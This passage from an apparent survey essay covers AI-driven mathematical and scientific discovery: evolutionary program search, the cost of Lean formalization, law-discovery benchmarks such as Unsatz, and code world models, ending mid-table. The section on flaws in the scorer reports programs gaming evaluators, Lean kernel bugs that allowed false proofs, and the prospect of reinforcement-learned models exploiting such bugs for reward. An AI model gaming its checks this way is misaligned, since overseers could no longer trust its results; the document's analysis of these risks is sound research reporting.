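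Other groups have since built on the design. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve to look for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without a forbidden pattern. The language model's weights stayed fixed during the search, whereas a rival approach, TTT-Discover, trains the model further on the problem it is trying to solve.

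The bitter lesson also applies to the search loop. In AlphaEvolve, people designed the rules for choosing which programs to revise, and the language model only proposes candidates. *AgentDiscover* follows Sutton's advice to leave discoveries to the system by letting the AI agent make these choices and keeping only a verifier outside its control. It also clears the agent's context from time to time, which saves computation and helps the agent find new ideas. *ImprovEvolve*, by contrast, adds basin-hopping, a classical optimization technique that repeatedly jumps away from a good solution and then improves the new one, and reports better solutions as a result. So human knowledge about how to search can still help, but replacing it would not require giving up programs as the output.

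### Proofs in prose and proofs in Lean

A formal proof is the strictest explicit format. Mathematicians writing for one another leave out steps that a colleague can fill in, but a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, has to include every step. For example, a textbook might state without proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. A Lean proof has to write the numbers as 2m and 2n, give m + n as half of their sum, and justify the algebra. Automated tools can supply many of these steps, but a small program called the kernel checks them all before accepting the proof. An accepted proof is a verified artifact, which anyone can check by machine without trusting the system that produced it.

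Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad allow a rough comparison between proofs written in code and proofs written in prose. In 2024 a DeepMind system built around AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved four of the six problems and reached silver-medal standard. In 2025 DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model that writes ordinary prose, solved five and reached gold. Eom Sang-il, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told Dong-A Ilbo that AlphaProof is slower because it has to prove everything in code. If Lean's library lacks a known theorem, AlphaProof has to prove it first, whereas a prose proof can cite it. Eom expects this disadvantage to shrink as the library grows.

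A year of progress probably explains more of the difference in scores than the format does. The start-up Harmonic also solved five of the 2025 problems, with proofs in Lean. *Magenta* (2026) reports that two provers each produced verified Lean proofs for every problem on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which is easier.

However, *Magenta* needed about 60,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning to cover all the problems with one prover, and about 900,000 with the other. The overhead of a formal format therefore depends heavily on the tools. The difference in total computation may not be 15-fold, because these counts exclude the work that each prover did internally.

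### What the formal version costs

On research problems, developers often look for a proof first and translate it into Lean afterwards. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives separate times for the two steps. The company's agents proved that, under the equations of fluid flow, speeds can grow without limit in a finite time even when the motion starts smoothly. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents launched, and the group that found it had about 10,000 agents working at once. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

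A less capable model, GPT-6 Astra, then wrote the Lean version in another 17 hours, which added about a fifth to the total time. OpenAI gives no token count for this step, so its share of the computation could be much smaller or larger than a fifth. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that formalizing the proof by hand would take 132,800 hours, or about 66 years for one person working full time.

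In other cases the discovery itself was cheap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the tokens needed to find ten new results cost roughly $2,000 in total. The model formalized each argument later, but OpenAI does not report what that cost. The $2,000 also covers only the successes. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said the company had tried other major problems without success.

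Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much work a formal proof can take when the library lacks the necessary background. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, so the task was only to translate known mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days in August 2026. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library they built on. That is about 100,000 lines for each of the 129 pages in Wiles's paper, but most of those lines prove results that Wiles could cite.

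Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded on a platform that kept a graph of all the statements still to be proved and their dependencies. The run used about six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that these tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model, and compares this with the £1 million, five-year grant for a human-led project to formalize the same theorem.

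Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company Axiom Math has used AI agents to translate the whole Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry, into Lean. Its 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines, or roughly 2,100 per page. This ratio is probably a better guide than Fermat to how much longer mathematics gets when translated from prose to Lean, because the Stacks Project contains most of its own background.

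Most of the computation can go into reading instead of writing. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports using 30.1 billion tokens to produce a 126,367-line library on the theory of quantum computing. That is about 238,000 tokens per line, of which the models wrote only about 680. The rest were input, because the model reread the file, the plan and Lean's error messages at the start of each attempt. In the Fermat project, Claude wrote about 460 tokens per line.

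Easier material costs far less. Josef Urban, using a different proof checker, produced about 130,000 lines of textbook topology in two weeks on a subscription costing about $100. *VERITAS* (2026) reports two to three cents for each additional proof on a set of easier theorems. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents often use much of their computation on failed attempts. It presents a system that estimates whether another attempt is worthwhile, which cut the average cost by 28.9 percent without solving fewer problems.

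A formal language can also help with discovery, so the time spent on Lean is not all overhead. Anthropic observes that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its ideas while it works on new results, much as it uses numerical simulations.

The most useful precedent for a Scientist AI may be the order of the steps. A developer could let a network reason in whatever way works best and require an explicit theory only at the end. In mathematics this loses nothing, because the kernel checks the final proof no matter how the network found it. In the mouse island example, the only check on the finished program is how well it predicts, and the network could leave out the considerations that drove its forecast.

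### Flaws in the scorer

The loop favours whatever raises the score. In the mouse example, a program that listed the three recorded answers would also have an average error of zero, but it would be useless for predicting a fourth year. The naturalist could catch this by scoring programs on years the language model has not seen.

Real candidates exploit less obvious gaps. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied people using AlphaEvolve, describes programs that got high scores by returning a type of data the evaluator wasn't built to handle. Agents with more freedom in the search have more opportunities to exploit the evaluator. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), in which agents design and run their own experiments, archived audits of evaluator access along with its results.

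Lean's kernel is about as reliable as a scorer gets, but it has had flaws. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. According to an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the file exploited a bug in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions, and Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to prove any statement, even when the user ran an extra tool called comparator. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one at the time, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

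In September the security company Trail of Bits found another problem, outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean had two ways of extracting part of a text, which gave different answers for extremely distant positions. Anyone could use that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Asking Lean to list that proof's assumptions would have revealed an extra one. Claude's proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and Anthropic ran it through both comparator and nanoda.

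People found these bugs by looking for them, with AI help. A model in training might find one because a false proof that exploits the bug earns the same reward as a real proof. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two people bet on whether this will happen. The one who expects it argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to train on formal proofs.

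Even a perfect kernel would check only that a proof establishes the statement as written. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that, for OpenAI's ten results, a mathematician must still confirm that each formal statement expresses the original problem. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement takes one line and already had an accepted version in Mathlib, but it can be slow for a paper full of new definitions. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a project that formalized papers in economics and computation. The project's input tokens alone would have cost more than $14,000 at list prices. The Lean code compiled, but nobody had finished checking that the formal statements matched the papers.

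During the Fermat run, Claude agents usually reviewed each other's statements before any agent tried to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records a false lemma that one agent approved and another rejected after working out a counterexample. Approving a false lemma could have wasted time without corrupting the result, because a false lemma has no valid proof.

In the empirical sciences, the scorer is the main obstacle. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate takes almost no effort, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) notes that a search cannot recover a property that its evaluator does not measure. If the two species of mice have always risen and fallen together, a program that includes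 buried seeds and one that does not may fit every count equally well. More rounds of search would not separate them, but removing B from part of the island might.

### Programs that nobody reads

A program can pass every check and still be unreadable. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 29,511 main theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, and Anthropic says the code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. A person reading one line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need more than six years to finish it. Anthropic thinks formal proofs should not replace explanations written for people.

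This matters less for a proof than for a theory of the island. A mathematician can find out whether the theorem is true by reading its statement and the list of axioms and letting the kernel check the 13 million lines. But the truth of the island theory depends on facts about the mice, which no kernel can check, so a critic has to read the program to find out that it leaves out buried seeds. AlphaEvolve's rock-paper-scissors programs come closer to what a safety project needs, partly because they are limited to ten adjustable numbers.

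This difference also affects the plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* to prove that an AI system will stay within agreed limits. Agents can now write very long proofs in days, which removes much of the reason the plan once looked impractical. But they have not made it easier to establish that the description of the world each proof relies on is correct.

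## Benchmarks in which a system must discover an unknown law

Several benchmarks test whether an AI system can discover the law of an unfamiliar simulated world from data. The designers built the simulation, so they know the true law and can compare the system's answer with it, which nobody can do for an open scientific question.

### Memorised laws and supplied variables

Language models are trained on text about most known laws of nature, so a benchmark made of textbook equations might only test their memory. LLM-SRBench (2025) instead uses rewritten versions of known equations, along with invented ones. But it supplies a fixed dataset with the variables already chosen, so the system only has to find a formula that connects them. NewtonBench lets the system choose its own experiments, and its 108 hidden laws are altered versions of 12 famous ones. For example, gravity might weaken with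 a different power of distance. A system can therefore use its memory of Newton's law to identify which variables matter and roughly how they combine. Even so, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models solved only about 30 percent of NewtonBench's complex tasks, and that slight measurement noise halved their scores.

Wiemann and colleagues built 22 worlds of moving particles whose physics differs more deeply from ours. In one, the force between particles periodically reverses. Others contain invisible particles or an extra dimension. The system releases test particles, observes their noisy paths, and submits a Python program that implements the law, along with a short explanation in words. To pass, the program's squared error on new paths must be below 10 percent of their variance, and the explanation must score at least 0.9 when another language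 model grades it against a human-written rubric. The strongest of eleven models passed about half the worlds and consistently failed where something was hidden. The model with the best predictions did not give the best explanations. It also gained less from extra rounds of experiments, which Wiemann and colleagues take as a sign that it fitted the data without revising its account of how the world works.

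*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the system even less to work with. A generator writes each hidden world as a new program and discards any that matches one of 300 named laws. The agent isn't told how many hidden quantities there are, and some of the measurements it receives may be worthless.

| Benchmark | Data | Hidden laws | Variables | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SRBench | Fixed | Rewritten and invented equations | Supplied | Matching formula, errors outside the range of the data |
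| NewtonBench | Up to 200 chosen experiments | 108 alterations of 12 known laws | Supplied | Matching formula, errors on data |
| DiscoverPhysics | Up to 16 rounds of experiments | 22 invented particle worlds | Some hidden | New paths, quality of explanation |
| Unsatz | Experiments bought within a budget | New programs from a generator | Some hidden | Unusual conditions, interventions, long runs |

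In all four benchmarks, the system is told to look for a law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a test without that instruction. Language models could handle objects and build tools in simulated worlds with altered physics, and only one of the twelve models discovered anything.

### How an Unsatz investigation works

One of the 80 Unsatz worlds resembles the mouse island. The agent can measure two populations and set the rate at which nutrients arrive. It is not told that there are two hidden stores of food, or that each population lives on one store while the *other* population depletes it.

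The agent has 243 units to use on experiments. An ordinary run uses 2 units, and a run from chosen starting populations uses 3. Holding one population at a fixed value for a while uses 8 and shows how that population affects the other. A run that starts outside the ordinary range uses 14 and can last three times as long. Reading the exact value of one hidden quantity at one moment uses 15.

The agent writes its theory as a program with at most 16 adjustable numbers, and the benchmark's software finds the values that best fit the data the agent has bought. The agent can fit as many programs as it likes, but only its last submission counts. Ji and colleagues test that program on starting conditions outside the ordinary range, on interventions, including some the agent could not buy, and on runs up to ten times as long as usual. In worlds without randomness, the agent succeeds if the program's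 error on the worst group of tests is less than a tenth of the system's variation.

### Language models against symbolic and neural methods

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. Seven other language models solved between 17 and 24.

Ji and colleagues also ran standard methods on the 64 worlds without randomness. The symbolic methods included sparse regression, which picks a few terms from a fixed library; PySR, a symbolic regression program by Miles Cranmer; and a search through complete programs in the benchmark's language. They ran an ordinary neural network on 12 worlds in which inputs directly determine outputs. On 32 worlds that change over time, they used neural differential equations, in which a network learns how fast each variable changes.

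These methods cannot choose experiments, so each received up to three datasets per world, all within the agents' budget. One came from a procedure that had access to the true program and checked that the data were sufficient to fit it. Another contained the experiments GPT-6 Astra had chosen, and the third contained random experiments.

| Kind of world | Worlds | Symbolic methods together | Neural methods together | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
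|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing over time | 36 | 3 | 0 (32 tried) | 18 | 10 |
| Spread over space | 12 | 1 | not tried | 12 | 12 |
| Static or causal | 16 | 10 | 0 (12 tried) | 9 | 9 |
| Random | 16 | not tried | not tried | 9 | 7 |

The symbolic methods' total of 14 is generous, because it counts a world as solved if any method solved it with any dataset. The best single method on a single dataset was PySR, which solved 5 of 40 worlds using GPT-6 Astra's experiments. GPT-6 Astra itself solved 17 of the same 40. The language models' advantage disappears in the static and causal worlds, where the task is close to ordinary curve fitting.

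The neural methods solved none of the 44 worlds on which they ran, while GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of these and Claude solved 12. These results are weak evidence about large unstructured predictors, because each network was trained from scratch on experiments from only one world. Someone who accepts the bitter lesson would expect a network to do badly under those conditions. Ji and colleagues did not test a network trained on thousands of other worlds, or ask the language models to predict outcomes without writing a program.

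The results are more informative about search. The search through complete programs solved none of 40 worlds with 512 candidates each, and an enlarged version with 4,096 candidates solved 2 of 48. The nine language models fitted or submitted about 50 programs per investigation on average. As in mathematics, searching an explicit format takes far fewer candidates when a neural network proposes sensible ones. Spending more did not reliably help, though. GPT-6 Astra cost about $12 per world. Kimi K3 cost about $9 but solved no more worlds than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cost about $1.

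The intervention tests may matter most for a guardrail, which has to predict what an action would do. Counting only those tests, GPT-6 Astra would have passed 68 of the 80 worlds and Claude 64. Most failures occurred in unusual starting conditions or long runs.

### Why the agents failed

Ji and colleagues had the true programs, so they could tell whether an investigation failed because of the data or the agent's theory. For each of the 490 failed investigations, they removed the numbers from the true program and fitted new ones to the results of the experiments the agent had run.

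In 268 cases (55 percent), the refitted program passed the hidden tests. The agent had enough data but had not found the right form for its theory. In another 180 cases (37 percent), the true program passed only when the fitting software started from the correct numbers. The data were again sufficient, but the software would have missed the right numbers, so a correct theory could have looked wrong to the agent. The experiments were insufficient in only 42 cases.

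Better fitting would not have fixed the failed theories that the agents did submit. Ji and colleagues refitted 248 of the failed programs with a much larger computing budget, and none passed. They also swapped programs and data between agents. In worlds that GPT-6 Astra had solved, its programs passed in 193 of 210 cases when fitted to data from a failing agent's experiments. The failing agents' programs passed in 11 of 197 cases when fitted to data from GPT-6 Astra's experiments.

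Hidden quantities explain only part of the difficulty. When four of the models repeated 18 worlds with every hidden quantity made visible, their successes rose from 8 to 17 out of 72 attempts. Knowing which variables affect which others is also not enough. In a network of twelve variables, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash both found all sixteen arrows of the true graph. GPT-6 Astra used effects that level off as their causes grow and had an error of 0.094, while DeepSeek made every effect proportional to its cause and had an error of 0.97.

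The agents also tended to judge a revision by how well it fitted the data they already had. DeepSeek's last program for the ecology world reduced the error on its own data by 76 percent, but its error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. The revision removed a term that limited the second population at high numbers, and the new equation made that population explode above a threshold that DeepSeek's low-nutrient experiments never reached. In 235 of the 510 investigations with more than one submission, the last program predicted worse than an earlier one. However, only 7 of all 720 investigations ended with a failing program after an earlier submission had solved the world. An agent could correct this habit by testing revisions on experiments it has set aside, preferably ones in which its theory is likely to fail.

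Wiemann and colleagues cite an analysis that found similar lapses in AI agents across eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of their reasoning records and changed a belief after a refutation in only 26 percent.

### Reusing a theory in another world

A written theory can help a system that did not discover it. To test this, Ji and colleagues built pairs of worlds that share one mechanism but otherwise have different equations. An agent investigated the first world, and then a fresh copy of the agent investigated the second, sometimes starting from a program from the first world.

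Agents with a correct program for the first world solved the related world in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. On a control world that lacked the shared mechanism, the counts were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64, so the benefit seems to come from the shared mechanism and not from seeing an example program.

In 10 of these 15 successes, the researchers had supplied the correct program. The agents solved the first world themselves in only 6 of 35 studies, and passing on their program led to success on the related world in 5 of those 6. When their first program was wrong, passing it on led to success in 1 of 29 attempts. The test covered only four sets of worlds and did not include a network trained on the first world and then trained further on the related one.

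### A test that favours programs

Every hidden system in Unsatz is a program in the language that the agents use, so the approximation error is zero by construction. The correct programs are also short, with between 4 and 15 adjustable numbers and a median of 7. Ji and colleagues accepted a system only if its true program could be recovered from a feasible amount of data.

This design was necessary for tracing failures to their causes. But it means that Unsatz can't test how well explicit theories do when no short theory exists, as might be the case on an island with hundreds of species. The language is fairly broad, since it can express 362 of 368 named scientific models within the benchmark's limits. The exceptions include the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for nerve cells, which need 26 numbers. But that sample also favours short theories, because scientists tend to name the models they can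 write down.

The hidden tests also favour programs, because a correct formula works outside the range of its data and a small network usually does not. A safety project has good reason to value this ability to extrapolate, but many customers would pay for accurate forecasts of ordinary conditions. The gap between GPT-6 Astra, which solved 39 worlds, and the neural methods, which solved none, therefore does not measure the competitiveness tax.

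### Keeping several theories at once

An Unsatz agent has to commit to one theory, whereas the system in *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) keeps a pool of theories and gives each a posterior probability, much as the Scientist AI would. A language model proposes the theories, and conventional numerical software does all the calculations. The system then chooses the experiment for which its leading theories' predictions differ most. If even the best theory predicts poorly, the system prompts the language model for new ones.

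In the simplest version, a theory with k adjustable numbers and n observations receives

weight ∝ n^(−k/2) × probability of the data with the best-fitting numbers.

With 25 observations, each additional adjustable number divides the weight by 5, so it is worth adding only if it makes the data more than five times as probable. The penalty in the 2025 Scientist AI design instead applies to every bit of the description.

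Murphy tested the system on ChemBench, a set of 57 simulated enzyme reactions whose speed may depend on seven quantities, such as temperature and acidity. With up to 25 measurements per reaction, it generally predicted better than *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), a rival that combines a language model with PySR. For one reaction, Murphy's system had an error of 0.033 after 15 measurements, and the rival had 0.750. The rival's formula contained the constant 1.49 × 10^−69 and temperature raised to the power 25.8. But on a reaction with an unusual power law, Murphy's system chose the wrong form and the rival did better. Murphy's system also started with nine standard enzyme mechanisms in its pool, and the hidden laws were standard mechanisms or combinations of them. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the kind of built-in content that Sutton warns about.

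Murphy also gave the same language model the same experiments and had it predict new outcomes directly, without writing a theory. It did worse this way on the enzyme reactions, simulated diabetes patients and simulated nerve cells. Murphy cautions that the theory-writing system could also use numerical fitting and simulation, and that the two approaches did not use equal computation. The result is still good evidence that writing a theory can help when data are scarce.

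The diabetes test avoids the main bias of Unsatz. The simulator has 13 hidden variables, but the system's theories could have at most six, so none could match the simulator exactly. After six six-hour episodes, the system predicted a patient's blood glucose better than direct prediction and two standard statistical methods did. Murphy did not include in the comparison a neural network trained on many patients, which might be the strongest competitor in practice.

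Whether a theory could represent randomness also mattered. For one kind of simulated nerve cell, theories with random fluctuations had an error of 0.38, compared with 7.41 for theories without them.

*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) also treats the search for a theory as Bayesian inference over programs. In either system, the probabilities only compare theories that the language model has proposed. If it proposes a single theory, that theory gets all the probability, even if it is bad. Murphy's check for poor predictions can catch a false theory only if it fits the data badly.

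### False mechanisms that fit well

Suppose that the naturalist always counts equal numbers of the two species of mice. The food left for A follows this rule, where `supply` is the number of A mice that the food could support if B were absent:

```
food_A = 1 - (A + overlap*B) / supply
```

The three theories in the table make identical forecasts whenever A and B are equal. All three predict that 600 mice of each species is a stable number, and they give the same forecast for every step of the recovery from a drought that halves both species. But their forecasts differ if species B is removed.

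| Overlap | Supply | A one year after removing B | A in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 0.5 (true) | 900 | 680 | 900 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 720 | 1,200 |

A preference for short theories makes this worse. A program with no overlap can leave out B. If this saves ten bits, the length prior makes that program 1,024 times as probable as the true one, and more years with equal counts would not change the ratio. The system would be almost certain that removing B has no effect. In a real record the counts would sometimes differ, which would slowly correct the mistake.

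*When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (2025) proves that different equations can produce exactly the same behaviour in systems that are not chaotic. Data from a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow quickly, can determine its equations much more fully. It may therefore be hard to identify the equations that govern a stable system, even when its behaviour is easy to forecast.

Researchers have found false mechanisms in practice too. Engel fitted flexible but readable models to neural activity and found that many predicted the data equally well without matching the correct hypothesis. Comparing models fitted to different samples of the data, and keeping only the features that recurred, worked better. *LLM-AutoSciLab* gives an example from NewtonBench in which the true law combined a restoring force with a complicated form of friction. PySR found a formula with low error, but it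 included an unnecessary sine term. Language models working without experiments designed to separate rival theories gave the textbook law for a spring and missed the friction.

Programs with false mechanisms passed even the demanding tests in Unsatz. Of the 230 final programs that passed, only 6 had the same terms as the true program. Many of the others were probably different ways of writing nearly the same behaviour, but 53 had the wrong dependencies or the wrong number of hidden quantities. In GPT-6 Astra's program for the ecology world, both populations deplete both stores of food, whereas in the true program each population depletes only the store that the other lives on. The program's predictions passed every group of tests, but someone who read it to learn how the populations compete would form a false belief.

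Unstructured predictors also have this problem, and their mistakes are harder to see. In *NeuronDiscover* (2026), which uses simulated brain tissue, a neural network made the most accurate forecasts, but a hybrid of equations and learned corrections better identified which relationships were real. *Position* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery with machine learning, warns that language models can hide the problem by giving one fluent explanation for data that many explanations would fit.

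The most direct remedy is to run an experiment for which the surviving theories predict different results, as in Murphy's system. If a Scientist AI has a fixed dataset, people or another AI system would have to run such experiments and add the results to the dataset.

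## World models written as code against learned predictors

Unsatz compared language models that write theories with small networks trained from scratch. A more realistic comparison is with a large language model that answers directly, without writing a theory. Researchers have made this comparison in games, puzzles and simulated environments, where a language model can write the whole world model as a program, called a code world model.

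WorldCoder (2024), by Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis, was an early system of this kind. Its agent acts in an environment and records what happens, and a language model writes a Python program that predicts the result of each action. According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), WorldCoder needs relatively little experience and can move to a new environment by editing its code. But *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Tang, Key and Ellis tested it on only two grid worlds and variants of the same tasks.

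### Writing a simulator and searching in it

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to ten two-player games, four of which they invented so that the language model could not have seen them before. The model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the rules in plain language and the records of five games played with random moves. It writes a Python program that lists the legal moves, updates the position after each move and keeps score. Each recorded move supplies a test, which the program passes if it correctly computes the position after the move from the position before. The model then corrects failures in a search loop like AlphaEvolve's, which favours versions that pass many tests or have had few revisions. The loop stops when a program passes every test or after 500 attempts.

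A planner then searches for good moves by running 1,000 simulations in the finished program before each real move, concentrating on the moves that have turned out well so far. In games with hidden cards, the language model also writes a function that guesses what the player cannot see.

The code agent played against Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, which had the same rules and records but chose its moves directly, and against a copy of its own planner that searched in the true game program. The table covers the seven games that end in a win, draw or loss, with 200 matches per pairing. Accuracy is the share of new moves whose result the written program predicted correctly.

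| Game | Accuracy | Wins–draws–losses against Gemini | Wins by Gemini's forfeit | Wins–draws–losses against the true program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 5–195–0 | 0 | 0–200–0 |
| Connect Four | 100% | 200–0–0 | 3 | 97–0–103 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe (new) | 100% | 182–1–17 | 0 | 125–0–75 |
| Small chess variant (new) | 100% | 200–0–0 | 189 | 67–73–60 |
| Backgammon | 99.93% | 200–0–0 | 200 | 15–0–185 |
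| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 100% | 166–8–26 | 16 | 17–173–10 |
| Hand of War (new, hidden information) | 98.1% | 68–14–118 | 16 | 51–16–133 |

The scores against Gemini overstate the benefit of code. Players could not see which moves were legal, and Gemini lost every game of backgammon and nearly every game of chess by failing to make a legal move in time. A list of legal moves would have prevented most of these losses. Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are fairer tests because Gemini hardly ever forfeited. The code agent won 382 of 400 games across these two games.

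Even these two results do not show how much of the benefit came from the code and how much from the search, because no opponent searched in a learned model of the game. DeepMind's MuZero had searched in a learned model years earlier and matched AlphaZero, though it learned from far more than five games.

The method did worst on games with intricate rules. Gin rummy has a scoring phase with several steps, and after 500 attempts the best programs still got about a quarter of new moves wrong. The code agent still beat Gemini at gin rummy, because Gemini forfeited almost every game. Against the true program, the code agent forfeited 94 percent of its games.

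Lehrach and colleagues also tried amortizing the search, much as Bengio proposes to amortize inference. They trained a small network for 10 million steps inside the written program so that it could choose moves immediately, without searching. In Connect Four it won 92 of 100 games against Gemini when it moved first, but only 2 of 100 when it moved second. It had trained only against random opponents, which may explain the difference. The agent that searched in the same program was much more reliable in this case, winning all 200 of its games.

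### Why an accurate simulator can lose

In backgammon, the written programs were wrong about fewer than one move in a thousand, yet the agent that used them lost 185 of 200 games to the same planner using the true program. Lehrach and colleagues do not explain this result, but a later paper describes one way it could happen.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) first reproduced the advantage of code in a cleaner match. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a perfectly accurate Connect Four program on its first attempt, probably because it already knew the rules. A planner searching in that program beat the same model playing directly by 29 games to 1, and neither side made an illegal move. The match cost about 14 cents.

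He then looked for a rule that random players almost never trigger but good players often do. He took the small chess variant from the table, in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general, and added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals survive 100 moves. The tiebreak decides about 2.5 percent of random games, because random players usually lose their generals first. Competent players protect their generals, so it decides about half of their games.

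A program without the tiebreak can pass every test drawn from random games. It also agrees with the true game on more than 98 percent of the positions its planner visits, because the tiebreak only matters in the final position. But when the planner is about to lose a long game on pieces, it treats the game as a draw. Across 2,400 games against a planner whose program included the rule, it scored 40.4 percent, compared with 49.5 percent when both programs included it. Aguilar Martín measured this loss of 9.1 percentage points with a handwritten program that differed only in the missing rule. Programs that GPT-5.4 mini wrote from the incomplete rules lost more, about 15 points, probably because they had other small faults.

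The expected harm from a missing rule is

harm = c × (1 − r)^N,

where c is the loss in play when the rule is missing, r is the share of random games that the rule decides, and N is the number of recorded games used for testing. With r = 0.025 and 40 games, there is a 36 percent chance that the record contains no example of the rule. With 200 games the chance falls below 1 percent. For a rule that decides one random game in 10,000, it would still be 98 percent.

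The formula covers only rules that never appear in the record. In ten of twenty trials, the record included a game decided by the tiebreak, but GPT-5.4 mini never wrote a program that fitted it. Neither more examples nor a larger model from the same family helped. Aguilar Martín concludes that these models translate rules into code but do not infer missing ones. That is probably too pessimistic about newer models, since GPT-6 Astra worked out hidden mechanisms in more than half of the Unsatz worlds.

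A few tests in the right places can catch such an error. In Beacon, a hidden-information game built for this purpose, a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games and then lost every real game. Replacing one of the random games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault. The problem did not arise in simpler games with complete rules. For tic-tac-toe, a check of all 5,478 reachable positions found no errors that could affect the planner.

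An AI guardrail would face the same difficulty, because an AI that plans towards a goal looks for unusual situations, as a chess player does. If a world model wrongly treats a dangerous action as safe, a capable planner is more likely to find that action than a random test is. Learned predictors have this weakness too. A reader can compare code with a game's rulebook and notice that the tiebreak is missing, but there is no such rulebook for the natural world.

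### Long forecasts and continuous motion

A learned predictor's small mistakes at each step feed into the next. If it gets each step exactly right with probability 1 − ε, and the errors are independent, it gets all t steps right with probability (1 − ε)^t. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained language models reach about 99 percent accuracy per step in structured text environments. At that rate, 82 percent of 20-step forecasts and 37 percent of 100-step forecasts would be entirely correct.

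*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift in three small simulated worlds, including a software team with a backlog of bugs and a clinic with queues of patients. A language model wrote each world as code, and the code was exact in all 24 test runs of 20 steps. When a language model instead predicted each next state directly, it made at least one error in every run. A small neural network trained on 10,000 examples got every test case far outside its training range wrong, while the code got them all right.

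But the code's author had the rules in plain language, while the neural network had to infer them from examples. The language models were also small enough to run on ordinary computers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that code preserves known rules over long forecasts, but not that writing code is better for discovering unknown ones. A program with a wrong rule also gives the same wrong answer every time the rule applies. When the team used an especially weak model to write the code, their automatic checks accepted every program, though none was correct in all cases. The checks tested only whether a program ran and respected a few declared limits, such as a queue never becoming negative.

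Schwoebel and colleagues limit their claims to worlds with symbolic states, meaning states that can be described completely by a list of named quantities such as counts, prices and positions. They leave learned models to handle worlds where a system's only input is images.

Code has also done badly in some worlds whose states are lists of numbers. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of writing simulators from descriptions of 18 environments, many of them simulated robots. Some environments offer a few distinct actions, such as pushing left or right, and others require continuous ones, such as the force at each joint. The table gives results for simulators written by GPT-4.1 mini. The planning score is 0 for random actions and 1 for a planner that uses the true simulator.

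| Method | Accuracy, distinct actions | Planning score, distinct actions | Accuracy, continuous actions | Planning score, continuous actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder (reimplemented) | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| GIF-MCTS | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Agent2World | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

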